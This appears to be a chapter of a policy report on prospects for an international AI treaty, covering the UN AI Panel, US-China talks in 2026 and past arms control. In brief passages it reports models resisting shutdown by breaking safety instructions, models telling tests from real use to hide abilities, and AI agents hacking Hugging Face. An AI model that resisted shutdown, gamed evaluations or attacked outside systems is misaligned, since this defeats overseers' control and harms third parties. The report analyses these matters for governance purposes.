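Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates. When he put the list to the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

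The American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

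On its own, the American vote against the panel is weak evidence of strong opposition, because the United States had also stood alone against a routine text. At the meeting that adopted resolution 79/325, it forced a vote on a resolution, renewed every two years, about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Its delegate said the text duplicated the UN's own work and called it a "pro forma exercise".

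The same meeting also makes the American position on AI harder to explain. The Trump administration was already in office and was willing to force a vote that day, yet it let the AI resolution pass. Its complaint about the selection process could explain the change, since there was no list of members in August. But its claim that the UN had exceeded its mandate applied just as much to the August resolution.

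The 117 votes in favour do not show that those governments want limits on AI, because they were votes to appoint scientists to write non-binding reports. Among the supporters, the Chinese delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the Panel's Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

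The American reasons are more useful than the numbers. Most concern the UN's mandate, the way it chose the Panel, and the influence authoritarian governments might have over it. A direct agreement with Beijing could avoid these objections, as it could those to the Paris statement, though one with an international inspectorate would probably revive the worry about ceding authority. The argument about strategic competition, which echoes Vance's speech in Paris, is a reason to reject a limit negotiated in any forum.

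Nine days after the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the administration was not rejecting every international initiative. The declaration and the Panel are both non-binding, but the declaration did not create a body to report to governments every year on the dangers of American products.

### What the Panel found

The Panel first met in March 2026 and completed a preliminary report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, so the American vote did not keep American scientists out. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the Panel.

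The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between fast-improving AI and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". No summit text had used the word "catastrophic" since Bletchley. The Panel's members do not speak for governments, but their audience includes all of them.

Much of the problem with safeguards is that outsiders depend on the developers. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine. Like the International AI Safety Report, it also warns that models can tell tests from real use, which would let them hide dangerous abilities.

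The Panel reports that developers have no reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems. Scientists cannot guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and evidence is growing that some already violate them. In laboratory experiments, some models broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The Panel also reports that AI increasingly contributes to AI research, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make systems harder to control.

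These findings concern what developers cannot yet rule out, and they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen. In a press release by the United Nations (2026), Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Ressa went further and said the risks "to our species" were too high.

The findings on concentration are more precise. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models.

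These figures support the case for starting a treaty with Washington and Beijing. They also show how poorly votes in the Assembly match the power to build AI, since the other 191 members could pass any resolution but control only about a tenth of the computing power in those clusters.

### Where the Panel disagreed, and what it left out

The Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. But the report identifies no disputes between members and includes no minority opinions. At the February meeting, Britain had urged the members to publish rules for how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion. Readers still cannot tell whether the 40 members were close to unanimous about loss of control or had settled on wording that most could tolerate.

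The report is more open about disagreements among other researchers. Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15% relative to others in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages.

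The Panel also admits it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about some dangers. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered biological agents, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. There is limited evidence on whether existing governance measures work. Anyone designing a limit would need to know how great the danger is and which measures reduce it.

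Three more details bear on a treaty:

- The Panel calls "AI verification" an open challenge, but it means checking that a system works as intended, not that a state is keeping its promises. It offers little help with finding hidden chips or inspecting a training run.
- It recommends that governments combine binding law with voluntary measures. Its examples of binding law are legislation, regulation of particular sectors and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products). Treaties are not on the list.
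- It describes the AI summits and similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and says more sustained processes are needed. A UN platform, it adds, is "one promising option".

The last point is close to a policy recommendation. It may well be right, since the summits lacked a permanent structure, but a UN panel's view that the UN could host the discussion is not very strong evidence for it.

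*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, complained that the Panel had documented the harms without saying who profits from them, and argued that the problem "was never a lack of evidence, but a lack of political will".

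That is probably true of harms such as deepfake abuse, which are well documented. It is less true of frontier AI, where the Panel lists important gaps in the evidence. More research would not answer the main American objection, which was about who should have authority over AI.

Other critics doubted the Panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has not shown how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content. These are sensible precautions, but published rules for resolving disagreements would give sceptical governments more to check.

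The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Before then, the Panel plans briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. It has not announced one on loss of control, although it can issue briefs on pressing issues as they arise. In such a brief, the Panel could examine the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened later in the month the preliminary report came out.

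### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, compared with about 118 countries at the New Delhi summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

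Accounts also differ on whether the United States attended. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to its absence but also describes it as "outside of or peripheral to" the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States therefore took part, but it sent an adviser, while many other countries sent ministers.

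Before the meeting, the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted governments and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why the UN can gather so many countries without moving towards limits on AI. A government with no frontier developer in its country has more to gain from cheaper computing power than from a cap on models it could not afford to train.

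Guterres tried to get limits on AI onto the agenda. His four priorities for the Dialogue were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue.

The co-chairs' summary is more cautious. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views beginning to converge:

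1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them takes investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially protect children from harm.
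4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring countries together.

None of the four areas mentions red lines, loss of control, a treaty or any restriction on developing AI. Safety had its own session in Geneva but is not a separate area of convergence. Guterres raised these subjects, but the co-chairs did not count them among the points on which participants were coming together. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so governments did not have to accept even these four points.

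Five civil society coalitions had asked for more in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), urging the co-chairs to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples included mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, systems that select human targets without meaningful human control, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They also wanted a precautionary approach to become the baseline for developing AI.

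Most of these bans, like many of the examples in the Red Lines call, concern particular uses and would not slow frontier development. The ban on AI that increases chemical or biological threats is an exception because it might stop a developer from releasing a frontier model. It also covers a threat similar to one of the severe risks that ministers had agreed to define at Seoul. The coalitions based their proposal on existing human rights law, so governments would not have to accept a new principle. But human rights law does not indicate how capable a model may become before training should stop.

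Aneja and Gupta mainly criticize the Dialogue for lacking the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want it to single out the harms that researchers have already documented, then work on mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines for them. That order is reasonable, but the Dialogue could not take the second step under its present mandate. Governments would have to change the mandate or take the results to a body that can negotiate.

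The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its diplomats are familiar with the earlier attempt to define severe risks.

### Three scientific bodies compared

Supporters of the Panel often hope it will do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did for the climate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and governments adopted a framework convention on climate change four years later. The table compares the IPCC with the Panel and with the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and which Bengio also leads.

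| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Governments, which select scientists to write the reports | 40 experts in a personal capacity | More than 100 independent experts |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the main summary line by line | None | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |
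| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Mainly the risks of advanced AI |
| Original task included a treaty? | Yes | No | No |

The Panel may not make policy recommendations, and the IPCC now works under almost the same rule. The two differ more in what governments asked for at the start. In resolution 43/53 of 1988, the General Assembly asked for recommendations, prepared through the IPCC, on possible elements of a future climate convention, and the IPCC set some out in its first assessment in 1990. Resolution 79/325 contains no such request to the Panel, and governments sought scientific advice on AI without saying that they might want a treaty.

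Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, so they cannot easily dispute the science later. However, the procedure is slow and lets reluctant governments weaken the wording. The AI Panel's report does not need government approval, which avoids both problems but makes the report easier for governments to ignore. The United States opposed the Panel before it had written anything.

Reporting quickly matters more for AI than for the climate. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, that length would grow about 3.3-fold between one annual report and the next, and more than a thousandfold over six years. At the faster rate, it would grow eightfold in a year. The trend may not continue for six years, but an AI panel that took as long as the IPCC to report would be describing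 obsolete systems.

The comparison with the International AI Safety Report also raises doubts about whether the Panel was needed at all. Bengio leads both efforts, and participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noticed that the two reports raise many of the same concerns. The Panel also cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for its central idea, that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear because clear evidence may come too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation of the danger.

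The Panel's contribution is mostly political. It has a mandate from the General Assembly, a duty to present its findings to governments, and members from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Burkina Faso that had little part in the early summits. It also covers AI's benefits and local problems that matter to those countries, which may make their governments more willing to read the chapters on extreme risk.

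However, the Panel does little to solve the problem of American participation. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members and is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel's report, which has the broadest membership, and the Safety Report, which focuses most narrowly on risk, therefore both lack the support of the government whose companies lead the field.

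### What the UN could prepare

The UN's work supplies part of what a treaty would need. Its scientific panel, which has Chinese, American and Russian members, has agreed that developers cannot reliably control highly autonomous AI. Governments that want a limit can cite that finding without relying on a company or a campaign group. However, the main powers have not yet accepted the finding in any text.

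The 2027 consultations are the best opportunity for governments to finish the list of dangerous AI abilities that ministers planned at Seoul. Even a short list would be more specific than anything governments have agreed since 2024. But the resolution leaves the "priority areas" open, so they could just as easily choose capacity-building and child protection, on which views had already begun to converge in Geneva.

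Some of the participants Tanner and colleagues cite had modest expectations of the UN. One thought its most plausible role was to coordinate the many existing bodies rather than create new rules. The group was sceptical that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. On that view, the UN could help extend an agreement between the two countries to others but could not substitute for it.

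## July to December 2026: US–China talks and preparations for the Geneva summit

While the UN prepared its next round of talks, the United States and China, the two countries with the most to give up under a binding AI treaty, began to talk to each other. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI at the last two meetings.

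### Why limits returned to the agenda

AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing, most notably in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for ways to pace AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for global cooperation to pace development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting.

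Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. Unlike the UN's new AI bodies, the Council can deal with military uses of AI and adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto such decisions, so the Council could not impose a limit on either of them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

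Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase to prepare the AI part of Xi's visit. American officials proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to War on the Rocks, Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

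The White House announced the result in a fact sheet late on 25 September. The two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word except in three places:

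- The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI and names the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November.
- According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government did not use it even in the text that announced the agreement.

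The difference in names has little effect on what the two sides promised, but it could mislead readers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not cover the superintelligence that the draft treaties would ban.

The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation differs more in substance. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) treats this as the main Chinese message of the visit. The account also affirms that AI must stay under human control. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

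The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

If an agent escaped from a test at an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials could see that the attack came from the United States and might suspect the American government. American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and describe how to block the agent. This would help both countries, even if they didn't trust each other on anything else.

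However, the published texts do not require either government to report an accident, and neither could check the other's explanation. A full explanation might also reveal what an unreleased model can do, which is the kind of secret each side most wants to keep from the other. Washington would therefore have reason to say as little as possible when China most needed details.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

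### Bessent's terms for the dialogue

On 10 November, Bessent set out the American plan for the talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the talks would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of AI and for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

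The exchange on testing is the most promising part of the dialogue for supporters of a treaty. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so the dialogue could give American and Chinese testers a chance to find discrepancies like those in the institutes' pilot. But Bessent described only what he expected to happen, and an exchange of methods would not give either country access to the other's models.

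Bessent had sounded very different two months earlier, when he said at an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since a government can try to win a race and still want to avoid accidents. But they limit the dialogue to modest results, because any measure that made the United States lose its lead would defeat the goal Bessent considers most important.

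### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews highlighted the contrast in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

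The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presents the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

The two governments did not put this understanding into a treaty, which would have made it a binding limit on the use of AI, though not on its development. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*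 points out. Beijing has therefore published nothing that could be used to hold it to Bessent's description.

That day, after a joint meeting, the two leaders and President Vladimir Putin of Russia reaffirmed in a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That wording was decades old, so it was easier to agree on than new language about military AI. The absence of such language may therefore reflect a lack of time as much as a lack of commitment.

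Xi and President Biden had used similar language in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bessent's version is broader, because it covers every major military action, but it is also much vaguer. A decision to launch a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to identify, whereas Bessent's version doesn't define "major" or specify how much human involvement is required. An officer might have to approve each strike, or it might be enough to approve a whole operation and let software choose the targets.

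Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. He also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Officials in the dialogue could usefully go through a list of situations, such as a drone losing contact with its operator, and ask what each military would do.

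Even a precise rule would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a weapon waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The American armed forces are also expanding their use of AI. At the end of September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

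### What neither government offers

Trump's statements on AI regulation after Shenzhen were mixed. At the APEC summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", though he acknowledged "some bad elements". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* reported the interview and noted that Trump has repeatedly favoured as few rules as possible. Back in Washington, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

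These remarks are consistent if Trump objects to rules made by many governments but not to a bargain with Xi. That would fit the record so far, since American officials attacked the UN's AI bodies and then set up a dialogue with Beijing. Trump's apparent openness to a bargain is the best evidence from these months that a treaty could start with the two powers. But he told Fox that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap on the computation used to train models would very likely reduce the value of American AI companies, so his condition seems to exclude the kind of limit the draft treaties propose.

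Bessent also argued against holding American companies back. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, mostly Chinese ones, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The second is a reasonable objection to a pause by the United States alone. It is a weaker objection to a limit that also applied to China, because attackers' models would then improve more slowly, although dangerous models that already exist would remain in use.

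Beijing has not offered a slowdown either. Xi has called for human control of AI and spoken against its misuse. This sounds more cautious than anything Trump has said, but a Chinese company could follow both principles and still train larger models every year. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and AI is central to that goal. An agreement to stop at today's level would also be a bad deal for Beijing, because it would leave China behind the United States when it hopes to catch up.

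The United States restricts Chinese AI development through export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that NVIDIA's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own.

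Washington could offer to relax these controls in return for Chinese limits and inspections. But the controls may also persuade Chinese officials that an American proposal to cap computing power is another attempt to keep China second. In December, Congress was considering further measures in the annual defence bill, including a way to track licensed chips, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. Tracking chips would produce some of the records that treaty inspectors would need, although China would have little reason to trust records that only Americans kept.

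### Why analysts call these steps confidence-building

War on the Rocks argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are meant to avoid a war that neither side wants. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

The same test can be applied to everything the two governments announced or described by late November:

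| Step | Who has stated it | What is left open | Would it slow frontier development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Agenda and participants | No |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count and what each side must report | No |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | Which tests and which models | No |
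| Humans involved in major military actions | Bessent, in an interview | "Major", the degree of involvement and monitoring | No |
| "Moderate" safety regulations | Trump, in an interview | Almost everything | Unclear |

These steps address a real danger. During the American military operation against Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks. It also cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend using nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Even if a government doesn't give AI control of its weapons, such errors could lead officials who rely on AI for warnings and advice to make a terrible decision.

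Cold War experience suggests that confidence-building can help with this problem. The United States used its hotline to the Soviet Union to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries agreed on ways to reduce the risk of crises at sea. These measures were useful while the rivalry continued, and Bessent describes a continuing rivalry over AI.

These measures were also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks adds that negotiations over such measures can become an end in themselves. This is a particular risk for supporters of a treaty, because two governments could meet regularly for years, describe each meeting as progress and never discuss a limit.

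The prospects for arms control in general are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the two governments have not agreed to renew its limits. Governments may find limits on software even harder to accept than limits on missiles, which satellites can count.

The talks still have some value for someone who wants a binding limit, because the incident channel resembles the secure channels that MIRI proposes as an early step. If the two governments go on to tell each other about their most important systems, that would be a much better sign of movement towards a treaty than frequent meetings between their leaders.

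### China's proposal for a world body

China has separately promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that would include other countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai, the organization's possible headquarters. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones.

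The proposal appeals to the governments that ranked help with AI capacity first in their submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue. It would also give China a founding role, which it lacks in the G7 and the OECD. China might use such an organisation to spread its technical standards and win customers for its AI companies, much as the United States is doing through its export programme.

The plan is less useful for limiting frontier AI. An organisation built around access to AI has no obvious reason to restrict it, and the Trump administration is unlikely to join a Chinese-led body when it objects even to the UN's. Without the United States, the organisation could at most bind China and its partners, and China would be restraining itself while its main rival went ahead. The organisation might be more helpful after the two powers reach a bargain, when Beijing could use it to bring in countries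 that distrust Washington.

### Before the Miami meeting

By early December the two presidents were preparing for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not pursuing the country's "strangulation", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific.

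The two countries' armed forces had made more visible progress than their AI officials. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents involving ships and aircraft, but disagreements within the American administration had slowed it. Rules on AI incidents may take much longer, because they lack the decades of precedent that exist for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air.

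Domestic pressure for something stronger was growing. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might not keep control of superintelligence, and Representative Ansari cited the essay in support of a ban. But the Miami meeting was between the two presidents, and neither had asked for a ban.

### Geneva, June 2027

The summit series that began at Bletchley will continue in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second Global Dialogue. In August 2026, the Swiss government set out plans to focus the summit on AI as a driver of innovation and on the conditions for developing it in a trustworthy way (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The Swiss newspaper Blick (2026) gives the budget as six million francs and calls it rather modest compared with earlier summits.

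Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government. This makes Trump and Xi less likely to use the summit to strike a bargain. The summit's text need not be weaker as a result, since ministers produced the most specific plan of the series at Seoul, while presidents and prime ministers attended the Paris and New Delhi summits. But ministers for digital affairs usually have little authority over military AI or export controls, which would be central to any limit that the United States and China negotiated.

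Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, hopes for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. That would improve on the earlier pattern, in which each host chose a new theme and nobody had to report on the previous one. The governments at Seoul also planned to continue their work at the next summit, but France, the host, dropped it. Rösti's plan will depend on whether the Emirates share his priorities.

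Rösti told a Swiss industry meeting that the state should regulate only as much as necessary, and that companies should set their own guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI. He told Blick that too many rules could keep companies away from Switzerland, and that the country's direct democracy can absorb risks without so many rules. He also welcomed large American developers' decision to slow down, because serious damage would ruin their reputations.

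His concern about deterring companies is reasonable for a small country that acts alone, but it supports the case for common rules, since a company cannot escape a limit that applies everywhere. His point about direct democracy is weaker, because Swiss voters can decide how Swiss hospitals or schools use AI but not what a laboratory in California trains. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause suggests that concern for reputation alone does not keep a developer to its commitments for long.

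Members of all six groups in the lower house of the Swiss parliament have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, said that AI cannot regulate itself, while Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that the members also asked for more money and an explicit target. Although the concern crosses party lines, a majority of the house may not share it.

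A result can be verifiable without being legally binding. The Seoul pledge required companies to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, so outsiders could later count how many had done so. Governments in Geneva could set themselves similar tasks, such as publishing a list of dangerous capabilities by the 2028 summit or naming a body that other countries can contact about incidents. These tasks would require no treaty and would fit within Rösti's planned declaration, but he would have to add them to an agenda he has so far devoted to innovation and trust.

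## How earlier treaties came about, and the AI convention that already exists

Governments have agreed to limit other dangerous technologies, sometimes while preparing for war with each other. Those efforts show roughly how long a treaty takes, what prompts governments to negotiate and what happens when nobody can check compliance. One binding treaty on AI already exists, but few supporters of a halt would say it is what they are asking for.

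### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began within months of Hiroshima. In December 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then proposed strict international control of the raw materials for bombs. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, added penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. He presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946.

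Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet proposal to prohibit nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the ban first. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority was of no use because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

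The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's files, suggests that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Stalin did approve a call for international inspection that November, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

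Beijing could make Molotov's complaint about an American proposal to cap AI, although a cap would disadvantage China less than Baruch's plan would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, whereas China already has developers within months of the frontier.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, in a disarmament package that the Arms Control Association considers mostly propaganda. Formal talks with the United States and Britain opened in October 1958. The talks usually collapsed over verification, because the Americans and British wanted on-site inspections and the Soviets strongly opposed them. The three governments seemed close to agreement in 1960, until the Soviets shot down an American spy plane.

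History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed* credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with reviving the test ban talks. The crisis made both sides keener to agree, but they still disagreed about inspections. The negotiators avoided that dispute by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they then needed only 12 days in Moscow to agree to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force in October 1963.

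Underground testing continued for three more decades after the compromise, and the comprehensive ban that governments completed in 1996 has still not entered into force, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes. France and China refused to join even the partial ban.

A similar compromise on AI would restrict only what each side could observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. That might be much easier to negotiate than MIRI's proposed inspections of training code, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved.

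The effort that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began before the missile crisis. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations in December 1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The crisis may still have added urgency. Five months after it, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

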